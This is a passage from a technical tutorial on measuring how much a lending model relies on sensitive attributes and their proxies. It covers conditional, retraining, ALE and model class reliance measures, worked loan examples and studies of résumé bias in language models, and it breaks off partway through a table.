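Conditional importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on information that only one column supplies. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts promotions from age and wealth, which are correlated. Shuffling wealth among people of the same age shows how much the model relies on information in wealth that age doesn't provide. Retraining importance measures how much accuracy a developer would lose by removing the column and retraining the model on the others.

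### Three losses for Model 1

To find the conditional importance of A in the thousand loans, the auditor divides the applicants by P and shuffles A within each half. Of the 500 people with P = 1, 450 have A = 1 and 50 have A = 0, so a person's value of A changes with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The probability is the same for the people with P = 0. On average, 180 of Model 1's decisions flip, compared with 500 in an ordinary shuffle. Of these 180, 144 go from right to wrong and 36 from wrong to right. Mistakes therefore rise from 200 to 308, and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.308.

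To find the retraining importance, the auditor trains a new model on P alone. The best such model approves everyone with P = 1, as Model 2 does, and has a loss of 0.26.

| | What the decisions follow | How often it matches the real A | Loss | Rise in loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Model 1 | A | 100% | 0.20 | – | – |
| Retrained without A | P | 90% | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.30 |
| A shuffled among people with the same P | Shuffled A | 82% | 0.308 | 0.108 | 1.54 |
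| A shuffled among everyone | Shuffled A | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.5 |

The losses differ because the decisions follow columns that match the real A for different shares of people. Decisions are wrong for 20% of the people whose column value matches their real A and for 80% of the rest, so the loss is 0.8 − 0.6m, where m is the share of people whose values match.

All three results are correct because each measures something different. An ordinary shuffle removes everything column A reveals about a person. A shuffle among people with the same P removes only what A adds to P. Retraining without A removes the same information but also lets the new model use P directly. Model 1 never learned to use P, so after the conditional shuffle it relies on a value of A drawn at random from people with the same P, which is a less accurate predictor than P itself.

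The gap between conditional and retraining importance depends on the loss. If the models output probabilities and the loss is squared error, the conditional importance of A is 0.0648 and its retraining importance is 0.0324. Under squared error, conditional importance is exactly twice retraining importance whenever both models predict the true average outcome for people with the same inputs. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) includes a factor of one half in its definition of conditional importance, which makes the two equal in this case.

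### Matching, weighting and shuffling residuals

P has only two values, so everyone in the example has plenty of people to swap with. Real records have many more columns, which leaves each person fewer matches, and Fisher and colleagues propose three ways to estimate the conditional loss.

Matching uses only pairs of people whose other inputs are identical. Common profiles are overrepresented among these pairs, since a profile shared by 800 people yields about 16 times as many as one shared by 200. The method therefore divides each pair's loss by the profile's share of the records.

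Weighting keeps every pair from the ordinary calculation but counts realistic combinations more heavily:

- weight = probability of the new value among people with these other inputs ÷ its probability among everyone

Giving A = 1 to someone with P = 1 has a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and giving them A = 0 has a weight of 0.2. An impossible combination has a weight of zero.

Both methods work best with a few columns that each take few values. Ten yes-or-no columns allow 1,024 profiles, more than there are loans in the example. If an auditor shuffles within profiles, anyone with a unique profile keeps their own value and adds nothing to the score. A conditional importance near zero may then mean only that people had nobody to swap with, so the auditor should report how many people shared a profile with someone who had a different value of the attribute.

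When inputs are continuous or numerous, Fisher and colleagues suggest shuffling residuals. The auditor predicts the column from the other inputs, subtracts each prediction from the real value to get a residual, shuffles the residuals and adds them back to the predictions. This assumes that the residuals have the same distribution whatever values the other inputs take. *Disentangled Feature Importance* calls a similar assumption restrictive in general, but notes that it holds when the inputs are independent or jointly normal.

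### A yes-or-no attribute needs a probability

A column of zeros and ones breaks that assumption. In the thousand loans, the average of A is 0.9 among people with P = 1 and 0.1 among people with P = 0. The residuals are 0.1 or −0.9 when P = 1 and 0.9 or −0.1 when P = 0. Moving a residual of 0.9 to someone with P = 1 gives them an A of 1.8, which doesn't correspond to any group.

The auditor should instead estimate the probability of each value:

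1. Train a separate model to predict the probability that A = 1 from the other inputs, without using the outcomes.
2. Run the lender's model on each held-out record with A set to 1 and again with A set to 0, and compute both losses.
3. Weight the two losses by the estimated probabilities of 1 and 0, then average over all records.

For someone with P = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The result for Model 1 is exactly 0.308, with no random shuffling. An attribute with five categories needs five probabilities and five runs.

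The importance is accurate only if these probabilities are. If the auditor's model gave 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the importance would be 0.156 instead of 0.108. If the model had memorised each person's group, every probability would be 0 or 1 and the importance would be zero. The auditor should therefore train the probability model on different records from those used for the score, and check that about 90% of the people given a probability of 0.9 have A = 1.

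Software for conditional importance doesn't always handle non-numeric columns. In the package by Burk and colleagues, the fast method of drawing new values assumes a normal distribution and accepts only numeric features, but a slower method based on random forests handles mixed data. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) warns that workarounds that apply normal-distribution methods to mixed data may perform poorly.

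### Conditional shuffling in random forests

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) introduced conditional shuffling to random forests. Strobl and colleagues point out that an ordinary shuffle preserves the data's structure only if the column is unrelated to both the outcome and the other inputs, so a high score may reflect a relationship with either. A conditional shuffle tests only whether the column is related to the outcome among records with the same values for the other inputs.

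Two variables can be correlated overall but not once a third is held fixed. For example, hospitals with more surgical complications also have more deaths, but the correlation disappears among equally ill patients, because hospitals that treat sicker patients have more of both.

Their method uses the splits that each tree has already learned:

1. Compute the tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag records.
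2. Choose the inputs to condition on, and collect every cutpoint at which the tree splits them.
3. Extend each cutpoint across the whole dataset, which divides the records into a grid of cells.
4. Shuffle the column within each cell and compute the accuracy again.
5. Average the fall in accuracy over all the trees.

One test of conditional shuffling used simulated data with 12 features, the first four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of those four. With conditional shuffling, the two strongest correlated features scored about the same as two independent features with coefficients of the same size. A correlated feature with a coefficient of zero still scored too high, but by much less than with ordinary shuffling.

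The similar scores for the correlated and independent features show that the conditioning was incomplete. With the true formula and squared error, full conditioning would give each of the strong correlated features only about 13% of the importance of its independent counterpart. The grid was probably too coarse to remove all the shared information, and the forest's tendency to split on correlated features may also have raised their scores.

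Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe importance as a scale from marginal measures, which don't account for the other inputs, to partial measures, which count only what a feature adds to them. In their comparison to choosing a medical test, a clinic that can afford only one test should prefer a marginal measure, while a clinic adding a test to one it already uses should prefer a partial measure.

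Their software uses a threshold to control how marginal or partial the score is. It tests each other input for association with the feature and conditions on that input only if 1 minus the p-value exceeds the threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer inputs to condition on, which makes the score more marginal. But p-values shrink as samples grow, so the same threshold can make a score more partial in a larger dataset. An auditor should therefore report both the threshold and the inputs that passed it.

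The two papers disagree about how much conditioning is safe. Strobl and colleagues wrote that, in theory, conditioning too strictly does no harm. Debeer and Strobl call conditioning on every other input overcautious, because the cells become so small that shuffling has little effect. The later view is safer for an audit, because a lender could use very strict conditioning to make almost any attribute look unimportant.

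### Shuffling on a normal scale

Borgonovo and colleagues adapted the residual method of Fisher and colleagues, which can produce values outside the range of the real data even for continuous features. Their procedure for one feature is:

1. Convert every column to a normal scale. The median value becomes 0, for example, and the value that exceeds 97.5% of the others becomes about 1.96.
2. Predict the feature's converted values from those of the other features, using a flexible regression.
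3. Subtract the predictions, shuffle the residuals across records and add them back.
4. Convert the results to the original scale, by giving each record the value that has the same rank in the real column.
5. Run the fixed model on the altered records and measure the rise in loss.

The conversion in step 4 keeps every new value within the feature's observed range. In an example with two features correlated at 0.95, ordinary shuffling scattered points far from the data. Shuffling residuals without the conversion brought the points closer, but some still fell outside the possible range. With the conversion, the shuffled points stayed among the original ones.

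Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records follow the same joint distribution as the originals if the features have a Gaussian copula. Features have a Gaussian copula if, once every column is on a normal scale, the columns together follow a multivariate normal distribution, so pairwise correlations describe all the links between them. The sine and cosine of a random angle don't meet this condition. For a given cosine, the sine has two possible values of opposite sign, so the regression predicts zero and the procedure shuffles the sine as freely as an ordinary shuffle would. A yes-or-no attribute also fails the condition, because a column with only two values can't be made normal.

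Hooker and Mentch designed a ten-feature simulation to study extrapolation, and its features met the condition. The new scores nearly matched the true conditional values for the linear model and the neural network but varied more for the random forest.

The results for the Boston housing data are less clear. Shuffling the residuals cut the linear model's score for large-plot zoning to 0.72 and its score for crime rate from about 95 to 0.65. Property tax and access to highways became the most important features, as they were for the neural network. But a variant that replaces the shuffled residuals with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that keep the links between them, left the zoning score at 54 rather than 0.72.

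Both variants come with a guarantee under the same condition. When that condition holds, they should give the same answer apart from estimation error. Such a large disagreement suggests that the housing data don't meet the condition or that at least one variant estimated the links badly. An auditor could run both and treat a large difference as a warning.

### When other inputs give the attribute away

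The main objection to conditional importance, which Zhu and Apley developed in December 2025, is that it shrinks as the other inputs become better at predicting the attribute, even if the model doesn't change. For a linear model with squared error and two correlated features on a standard scale, they derive:

- conditional importance = 2 × coefficient² × (1 − correlation²)

As the correlation between the two features approaches 1, the importance of each approaches zero. When the correlation is above about 0.87, each scores lower than an independent feature with half the coefficient.

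The same happens to Model 1 if P matches A more or less often than in the original example. However often P matches A, Model 1 approves everyone with A = 1 and refuses everyone else.

| How often P matches A | Permutation importance of A | Conditional importance of A | Retraining importance of A | Decisions that flip when A is switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.192 | 0.12 | 100% |
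| 90% | 0.30 | 0.108 | 0.06 | 100% |
| 99% | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 100% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, everyone with the same P also has the same A, so a conditional shuffle changes nothing. The importance is zero even though A is the only input the model uses. A lender could produce this result by adding a column that duplicates the attribute, even if the model didn't use the new column.

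The proxy P can also have zero conditional importance, as it does in Model 2, where it determines every decision. P adds no information about repayment beyond what A provides, so shuffling P among people with the same A leaves the model's loss at 0.26, even though it flips 180 decisions on average.

For a researcher studying what predicts repayment, this zero is the right answer. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) proves that conditional importance is doubly robust, meaning that it can identify a column that adds nothing to the others if either the prediction model or the model used to draw new values of the column is accurate. Model 2 is a poor guide to the role of P, but correct draws of P still give a score of zero. An auditor, however, wants to know about Model 2 itself, including its faults.

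Fisher and colleagues suggest conditioning only on inputs believed to influence the column of interest, as a possible compromise. Income and district don't cause a person's race or sex, so an auditor who followed this rule would often condition on nothing, which gives ordinary permutation importance.

### Importance from accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley's own measure, which adds up a model's responses to many small changes in one input, doesn't shrink when features are correlated. These sums are called accumulated local effects, or ALE. For a numeric feature such as age, the steps are:

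1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about the same number of people.
2. For each person, run the model with the feature at the lower end of their interval and again at the upper end. The difference is that person's local effect.
3. Join local effects from neighbouring intervals into curves that cover the whole range, each using one person from every interval.
4. Take the variance of the curves' values, across the people in the data and across the curves.

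A 34-year-old might have their age changed to 33 and 36 but never to 80. All the curves are the same unless the feature interacts with others. Interactions make the curves differ and raise the importance. The researchers recommend joining people whose other inputs are similar, because joining effects by size inflated the scores of tree models with noisy predictions.

A test on 10,000 simulated records compared the ALE measure with ordinary permutation importance, using a neural network, a boosted tree model and a random forest of about equal accuracy. By design, the second feature was more important than the third. Ordinary permutation importance put them in the wrong order for the random forest, while the ALE measure ranked them correctly for all three models. The ALE measure also took at most about 3 seconds per feature, compared with 10 seconds to a minute for 50 ordinary shuffles.

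Borgonovo and colleagues also tried two importance scores based on ALE. One was far from the true conditional values in the ten-feature simulation. The other gave the correlated pair the same importance as independent features with the same coefficient. Zhu and Apley would consider the second result correct, because they think a feature's importance in an additive model should depend only on its own effect. The two groups disagree mainly about what importance means, which simulations cannot resolve.

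The ALE measure is less useful for race or sex. A yes-or-no attribute has no small steps, so it can only change from one group to the other, as in a flip test. For a model that predicts a repayment probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × A, the variance of A's contribution is 0.09 however closely P matches A, but it would fall to 0.017 if one group made up only 5% of applicants. The measure also does not use outcomes, so it shows how much predictions change, but not whether they become less accurate.

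### Why retraining doesn't describe the deployed model

Fisher and colleagues object to using retraining importance as a measure of reliance because it compares two models and so does not measure how much either one relies on the column. They call the quantity it measures algorithm reliance, since the same training algorithm produces both models. In a simulation with two features, their original model had a model reliance of 3.47 on the first feature. The model trained without that feature necessarily had a reliance of 1, which means no reliance.

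Suppose the lender has deployed Model 2, which does not use A. An auditor who trains a new model on both columns would probably get Model 1, and a model trained on P alone would match Model 2. The retraining importance of A would be 0.06, even though the deployed model does not use it. Retraining can also miss a column that the deployed model does use. For the lender whose file records sex in three matching columns, retraining without one of them does not reduce accuracy, so that column's retraining importance is zero even if the deployed model uses only that column.

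The result also depends on how the auditor trains the new model. Less careful tuning would make the column look more important, and a different random seed could move the score either way. This is part of why Zhu and Apley reject retraining for this purpose.

Retraining is still the right test of whether a lender needs an input. American credit rules allow scoring systems to use age within limits, so a lender might reasonably ask how much accuracy it would lose by dropping age. If A stood for age, retraining without it would add 6 mistakes per 100 decisions in the thousand loans. Neither kind of shuffle gives that figure, because shuffling doesn't let the model learn to make better use of the remaining columns.

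### Matching the measure to the question

The figures in this table are for column A and Model 1. All are calculated from the share of wrong decisions, except the ALE figure, which comes from the predicted probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Audit question | Measure | Result | What the auditor needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do decisions change if only the attribute changes? | Flip test | 100% | The model and applicants' records | One extra prediction per record for each alternative value |
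| How much does the model's accuracy depend on the attribute? | Permutation importance | 0.30 | The model and held-out records with outcomes | One prediction per record per shuffle |
| How much does its accuracy depend on what the attribute adds to the other inputs? | Conditional importance | 0.108 | The same, plus enough records to model the attribute from the other inputs | One extra model per attribute, plus predictions for each possible value or shuffle |
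| How much accuracy would the lender lose by dropping the attribute? | Retraining importance | 0.06 | The training data, the training method and held-out records with outcomes | At least one training run per attribute, and about 15 to estimate the spread |
| How far do predictions move as a numeric attribute changes in small steps? | ALE importance | 0.09 | The model and applicants' records | Two predictions per record |

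## Proxies and attributes the model never receives

Model 2 uses only the proxy P, so column A has a permutation importance of zero. But the model still approves 90% of people with A = 1 and 10% of the rest, a gap of 80 points. A lender who approved exactly the people who repaid would have a gap of 60 points. If the auditor shuffles P instead, Model 2 approves half of each group on average and the gap disappears, so the whole gap comes from P.

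Deleting A from the data would not have helped much. The gap is 100 points with Model 1 and still 80 with Model 2, the best model without A. *FairML*, Adebayo's 2016 master's thesis at MIT, explains that deleting a column removes its information only if the other columns are unrelated to it, which is rarely true of data from banks, insurers or employers.

### How well the other inputs reveal the attribute

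An auditor can measure how strong the proxies are by reusing the classifier that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other inputs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports the AUC of such classifiers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in the Adult census data, 0.79 for age in the German Credit data and 0.68 for ethnicity in a set of American employment records. For A in the thousand loans, the AUC is 0.90.

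A high AUC shows that the information is available to the lender's model, but not that the model uses it. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) studied 30,000 credit records from Taiwan and predicted gender from the other inputs with an AUC of up to 0.65. The models they trained to predict default produced nearly equal outcomes for men and women on three standard measures. They conclude that the models discriminate through proxies anyway, but the AUC can't establish that, because a model can ignore the part of an input that reveals gender.

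Averages can also miss a proxy that reveals the attribute of only a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated a group that made up 20% of the records and a yes-or-no input that was "yes" for 1% of them. In the strongest version, about 92% of the people with a "yes" belonged to the group, yet the input's correlation with group membership was only 0.19 and its AUC was 0.51. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, therefore looks for the single value or range of an input that reveals the most:

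- strength of evidence = odds of group membership among people with that value ÷ odds of membership among everyone

Using odds makes the test equally strict for groups of different sizes. If the rule instead required 95% of the people with some value to belong to the group, the odds of membership would have to rise 19-fold for a group that makes up half the population and about 614-fold for one that makes up 3%.

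The auditor still has to choose a threshold. For P, the evidence is (0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 9. Sharma uses thresholds of 19 and 3 in different examples, so P would exceed only the lower one, although it causes Model 2's entire gap. The test also examines one input at a time, so it misses inputs that reveal the attribute only in combination.

All these checks require the attribute for each person in the audit data, even if the model never receives it. Lenders seldom have data on applicants' race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Sharma notes that these estimates pull the measured share of group members towards the overall average, which makes a real proxy look weaker than it is.

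### Removing the attribute's traces from the other inputs

Adler and colleagues measure indirect influence by altering the other inputs until nobody can use them to predict the attribute. They call this "obscuring" the data. For a sensitive attribute with two groups, the steps are:

1. Take a numeric input, such as income, and rank the people within each group.
2. Give people with the same rank in their own groups the same new value, halfway between their old ones. If the median income is $60,000 in one group and $40,000 in the other, both become $50,000.
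3. For an input with categories, such as district, change as few entries as possible to make each category equally common in both groups.
4. Repeat this for every input. If the model receives the attribute itself, remove the information from that column too.
5. Run the unchanged model on the new records and subtract its accuracy from the original accuracy.

Unlike a shuffle, this leaves the highest earner in each group as the highest earner, so the model can still use income to distinguish between people in the same group. With more than two groups, the new value is the median of the groups' values. A numeric attribute such as age has to be divided into bands first.

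For Model 2, the auditor changes P for 200 people in each group, so that half of each group has P = 1. Accuracy falls from 0.74 to 0.50, and the indirect influence of A is 0.24.

Adler and colleagues first tested the method on 6,000 artificial records with three columns that each determined the outcome. A decision tree used only the first column. In a direct audit, which randomised one column at a time, altering either of the other two did not change the tree's decisions. When they obscured the data with respect to either of those columns, only 53% of the decisions stayed the same.

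The Adult data similarly record education in two columns, once as a category and once as a number. In the direct audit of a decision tree, 98% of decisions stayed the same for one column and 92% for the other. With the obscuring method, the figure was 65% for both. Race had only a small influence on any of the models.

Another dataset covered 38,624 prisoners released from 15 American states in 1994. Three kinds of model predicted who would be rearrested within three years, and all three depended most on prior arrests, age at release and time served. Sex was among the four least influential inputs. The German Credit results were too noisy to rank the inputs, probably because the models were poor. Adler and colleagues then compared each model's new decisions with its original decisions instead of with the real outcomes, which gave a fairly consistent ranking.

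Adler and colleagues later compared their method with retraining a model on obscured data. On the artificial records, the two approaches ended with nearly the same loss of accuracy, which supports using the method on a model that the auditor can run but not retrain.

Obscuring one column at a time can miss columns that reveal group only in combination. Suppose two columns record coin tosses that match for everyone in group 1 and differ for everyone in group 0. Each column is half heads in both groups, so the procedure changes nothing. A model that approves people whose tosses match would decide every case by group, but the measured indirect influence of group would be zero. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that their procedure removes all of the influence.

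### FairML's projection

FairML, a software library based on Adebayo's thesis, handles correlated inputs differently. It treats each column as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per person, and subtracts the part of each other column that points in the same direction as the attribute:

- new column = old column − (old column · attribute ÷ attribute · attribute) × attribute

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. After the subtraction, the dot product of the new column and the attribute is zero, so they are orthogonal. FairML also changes the attribute itself, then measures how much the model's output changes. Fast Forward Labs' *FairML* (2017), a blog post about the library, presents the projection as a remedy for correlated inputs such as age and education.

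Projection removes only linear relationships. For the thousand loans, suppose the auditor first centres both columns by subtracting their averages, then applies the formula and adds the average of P back. The new values of P are:

| A | P | New value of P | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 450 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 450 |

The average is now 0.5 in both groups. A linear model that predicted a repayment probability of 0.26 + 0.48 × P would now give both groups the same average prediction, instead of 0.69 and 0.31. But if Model 2 approves everyone whose P is above 0.5, none of its decisions change, and the auditor finds no influence. Without centring, the same model would refuse everyone with A = 1, and its loss would rise by 0.27. An auditor could therefore report either no influence or a large one for the same model and records.

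Adebayo recognises the limitation to linear relationships and partly addresses it by adding powers, logarithms and products of inputs, and by using three other ranking methods. The thesis also audits a bank's models for credit limits and default risk, in which gender ranked last. This ranking is weak evidence of equal treatment unless the gap between men and women in approvals or credit limits is also measured.

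### Shuffling the attribute with its proxies

The simplest test for indirect influence is to shuffle the attribute and its suspected proxies as a block. To choose the block, the auditor can start with the attribute and keep adding the input that best predicts it, until a flexible classifier using the remaining inputs can predict the attribute no better than guessing. Ceccon and colleagues use a similar procedure to weaken proxies in their experiments, removing the input most correlated with the attribute each time. Correlation alone would miss the two coin-toss columns, so the auditor should also try pairs of inputs and any inputs that are suspect because of their history, such as postcodes.

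If nearly every input reveals a little about sex, a block containing all the proxies for sex will include nearly every input. The joint score from shuffling that block then measures little more than the model's overall accuracy. Choosing the blocks before seeing any scores helps, as does reporting results for several blocks, from the attribute alone up to the full block.

This table compares the methods on Models 1 and 2 and on the district rule, which approves all high-income applicants and, among low-income applicants, only those in the north.

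| | Model 1 | Model 2 | District rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the attribute alone | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Importance of the attribute and its proxy as a block | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Influence after obscuring the data | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Group gap | 100 points | 80 points | 30 points |

Besides hiding which column the model used, the joint score mixes what the proxy reveals about group with anything else it reveals about repayment. P predicts repayment only through A, so the joint score and the obscuring method agree for Model 2. District also predicts repayment among low-income people of the same group. A joint shuffle destroys that information too, while obscuring keeps some of it, which is why the district rule scores 0.12 on one and 0.09 on the other. (The second figure assumes that the auditor picks at random which people in each group change district.)

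### Inputs that are proxies and also predict repayment

People disagree about whether a lender may use an input like district. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who observed that criteria relevant to a sound decision can also be reliable proxies for group membership.

The case for keeping such inputs is that they help the lender identify who will repay. Among the 200 applicants, low-income people in group A repaid 80% of the time in the north and 50% in the south. In group B, the figures were 50% and 20%. If the lender dropped both group and district, its loss would rise from 18% to 30%. It could close the 30-point gap by refusing everyone with a low income, but this would also take loans away from 10 people in group B, 5 of whom would have repaid. Sharma points out that credit scores differ clearly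 between demographic groups, yet lenders generally accept them as legitimate inputs.

Some definitions of a proxy include this defence. Sharma cites one from the US Federal Reserve under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because of its association with the group. P would be a proxy under this definition, but district would not. Sharma objects that the same input could then be a proxy in one prediction task and not in another.

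However, an input may predict well because the records reflect past unfairness. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by corrupting training data. In the Adult records, they relabelled some or all high-earning women as low earners, trained a logistic regression without gender as an input, and tested it on records with the original labels. Without relabelling, the share of high earners the model correctly identified was 8 percentage points higher among men than among women. The difference grew to 21 points when they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women and to 55 when they relabelled them all. In the employment records, where the other inputs were poor predictors of ethnicity, relabelling every employed person in the disadvantaged group raised the difference only from 5 points to 9.

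Strong proxies let a model learn a bias against a group even if group membership is not an input. If the auditor's held-out data contained the same false labels as the training data, the model's biased predictions would count as correct, and the proxies would look like legitimate predictors. The lender's strongest argument, that district improves accuracy, holds only if repayment records are a fair measure. They are probably fairer than arrests or a manager's ratings, but people who pay higher interest because of past discrimination may default more often.

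Developers can adjust a proxy instead of deleting it. Sharma found that low educational attainment in Californian census data was a proxy for the category "some other race". Removing education lowered an income-prediction model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Three versions of one method adjusted the education values to reveal less about race and kept between 51% and 89% of the benefit of including them. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for proxies and suggests that lawmakers could cap how strongly a decision tool's inputs reveal protected characteristics.

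In medicine, attempts to reduce bias can involve adding race as well as removing it. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, and medical societies have removed it from several, including those for kidney and lung function.

An auditor can at least show what each choice would cost, but whether the price is acceptable is a question for lawmakers and courts.

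### Proxies in résumés

In hiring, the proxies may be hobbies or phrases in a résumé, so there is no separate column to shuffle. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 4,100 anonymised résumés. They wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, then made 40 variants of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnicities and two genders, while keeping the qualifications the same.

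The models inferred ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. Languages revealed most about ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender. When the models compared or scored candidates, they tended to favour the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models to explain their decisions sometimes widened the differences.

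Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, got a different result with nine models and 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney. They gave every candidate the same language entry and varied only the text about community involvement, activities and interests. The models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. But when the models scored candidates against a job description, the average difference in scores between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

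Chen and Xiao also found that models appeared heavily biased when forced to choose between two résumés, and that this apparent bias disappeared when the models could declare a tie. Forced choice can't explain the results of Tan and colleagues, who allowed ties, but the two studies used different models, jobs and cues. Chen and Xiao caution that most of their models shortlisted everyone, which left little chance of detecting a difference.

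Both studies had to measure the decisions separately, because a model's ability to infer someone's background doesn't show how it treats them. Another reason to measure outcomes is that a developer can train a model so that importance scores hide unequal treatment.

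## Model class reliance: the range across equally accurate models

Often several models are about equally accurate, but some rely on a sensitive attribute much less than others. A developer who wants the attribute to get a low importance score may be able to choose one of those models, without disguising anything. A low score can also happen by accident, because most training software returns only one model. Model class reliance, which Fisher and colleagues introduced, is the lowest and highest reliance on an attribute among all the models of a chosen kind that predict about as well as a reference model.

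### Why equally accurate models differ

The group rule and the district rule are equally accurate for the first lender's 200 applicants, but the group rule's reliance on group is 1.67 and the district rule's is 1. The rules disagree about only 20 people, all with low incomes. Ten are in group A and live in the south, and ten are in group B and live in the north. Half of each ten repaid, so each rule is right about 10 of the 20.

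For everyone else with a low income, group and district imply the same decision, so a rule can use either column. Shuffling shows which column a rule uses because it creates many more rows in which the two columns imply different decisions.

Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.

### The Rashomon set and its range

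Fisher and colleagues define the measure in two steps:

- Rashomon set = all models f in a class F with loss(f) ≤ loss(reference model) + margin
- model class reliance = [lowest model reliance in the Rashomon set, highest model reliance in the Rashomon set]

The class can include several types of model, such as all linear models and all small decision trees. The reference model can be one already in use or one trained on separate records. Both losses are defined as averages over the whole population, and an auditor estimates them from a sample.

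The auditor chooses the model class, the reference model, the loss and the margin, and the range depends on all four. The measure is therefore not model-free, though people sometimes call it that because it doesn't describe any single model. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) points out that the Rashomon set also depends on the dataset. The range does not depend on the training algorithm, since a model belongs to the set regardless of how it was produced.

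### Sixteen rules for the thousand loans

In the thousand loans, A and P divide the applicants into four types. A rule can approve or refuse each type, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules.

| Who the rule approves | Loss | Loss with A shuffled | Reliance on A | Reliance on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 (Model 1) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| A = 1 and P = 1 ("both") | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
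| A = 1 or P = 1 ("either") | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| P = 1 (Model 2) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| A = 1 and P = 0; A = 1 or P = 0 (two rules) | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| Everyone; no one; A equal to P; A different from P (four rules) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A = 0 and P = 1; A = 0 or P = 1 (two rules) | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 1.23 |
| P = 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| A = 0 and P = 0; A = 0 or P = 0 (two rules) | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
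| A = 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

With Model 1 as the reference and a margin of 0.06, four rules qualify by having a loss of at most 0.26. Their reliance on A ranges from 1.00 to 2.50. With a margin of 0.03, Model 2 no longer qualifies and the range is 1.65 to 2.50. An auditor who tested only Model 2 would report a reliance of 1.00 and would not learn that the most accurate rule relies entirely on A.

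Changing any of the auditor's other choices can also move the range:

- **Class.** If the class contained only rules that use a single input, Model 1 would be the only rule within 0.03, and both ends would be 2.50. If the table also held an exact copy of A, a rule could follow the copy and match Model 1's accuracy without using A. The range would then be 1.00 to 2.50 even with a margin of zero.
- **Reference model.** With Model 2 as the reference, all four rules qualify at a margin of zero.
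- **Loss.** Suppose that approving someone who defaults counts twice as much as refusing someone who would repay. Only Model 1 and the "both" rule are then within 0.06, and the range is 1.39 to 2.50.

Separate ranges for A and P don't show how reliance on one relates to reliance on the other. At a margin of 0.06, both ranges go down to 1.00, but none of the four rules ignores both inputs. The less a rule relies on A, the more it relies on P. *Variable Importance Clouds* keeps this information by recording each good model's reliance on all the inputs together.

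### Reading the two ends

If the upper end is low, no accurate model in the class relies much on the attribute, and Fisher and colleagues conclude that a developer could drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every accurate model in the class relies on it substantially. At a margin of 0.03, the lower end is 1.65, so any of the 16 rules that ignores A makes over 3 more mistakes per 100 decisions than Model 1.

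When the lower end of the range is near 1 and the upper end is high, accurate models can use the attribute or do without it. The margin then shows how much performance is lost without it. A model trained without A has a reliance of 1 on A. If the class contains that model, the lower end is at most 1 once the margin reaches the retraining importance, 0.06 here.

The lender with 200 applicants can do without group and lose no accuracy. There are 256 possible rules based on income, group and district, and four of them tie for the lowest loss, 18%. Their reliance on group ranges from 1.00, meaning none, to 1.67. If the lender used the group rule and argued that accuracy required it, that would be false on these records, because the district rule is equally accurate and doesn't use group.

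### Searching a class too large to list

An auditor can check 16 rules by hand, but a linear model has infinitely many possible coefficients. Minimising a ratio of two losses directly is also awkward. Fisher and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of the losses, which gives a limit on the ratio. For the lower end, the steps are:

1. Set T to the reference model's loss plus the margin.
2. Choose a weight w and find the model in the class with the smallest value of w × original loss + shuffled loss. Call that smallest value m.
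3. If m is not negative, every model with a loss of at most T has a reliance of at least m ÷ T − w.
4. Use a binary search to find the lowest w for which m is not negative and the model found in step 2 has a loss of at most T. That weight gives the tightest limit.

Step 3 works because every model's shuffled loss is at least m − (w × its original loss). Dividing by the original loss shows that the model's reliance is at least (m ÷ its original loss) − w, and a qualifying model's original loss is at most T.

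For the 16 rules and a margin of 0.03, T is 0.23:

| Weight w | Smallest sum m | Rule that attains it | Lower limit on reliance |
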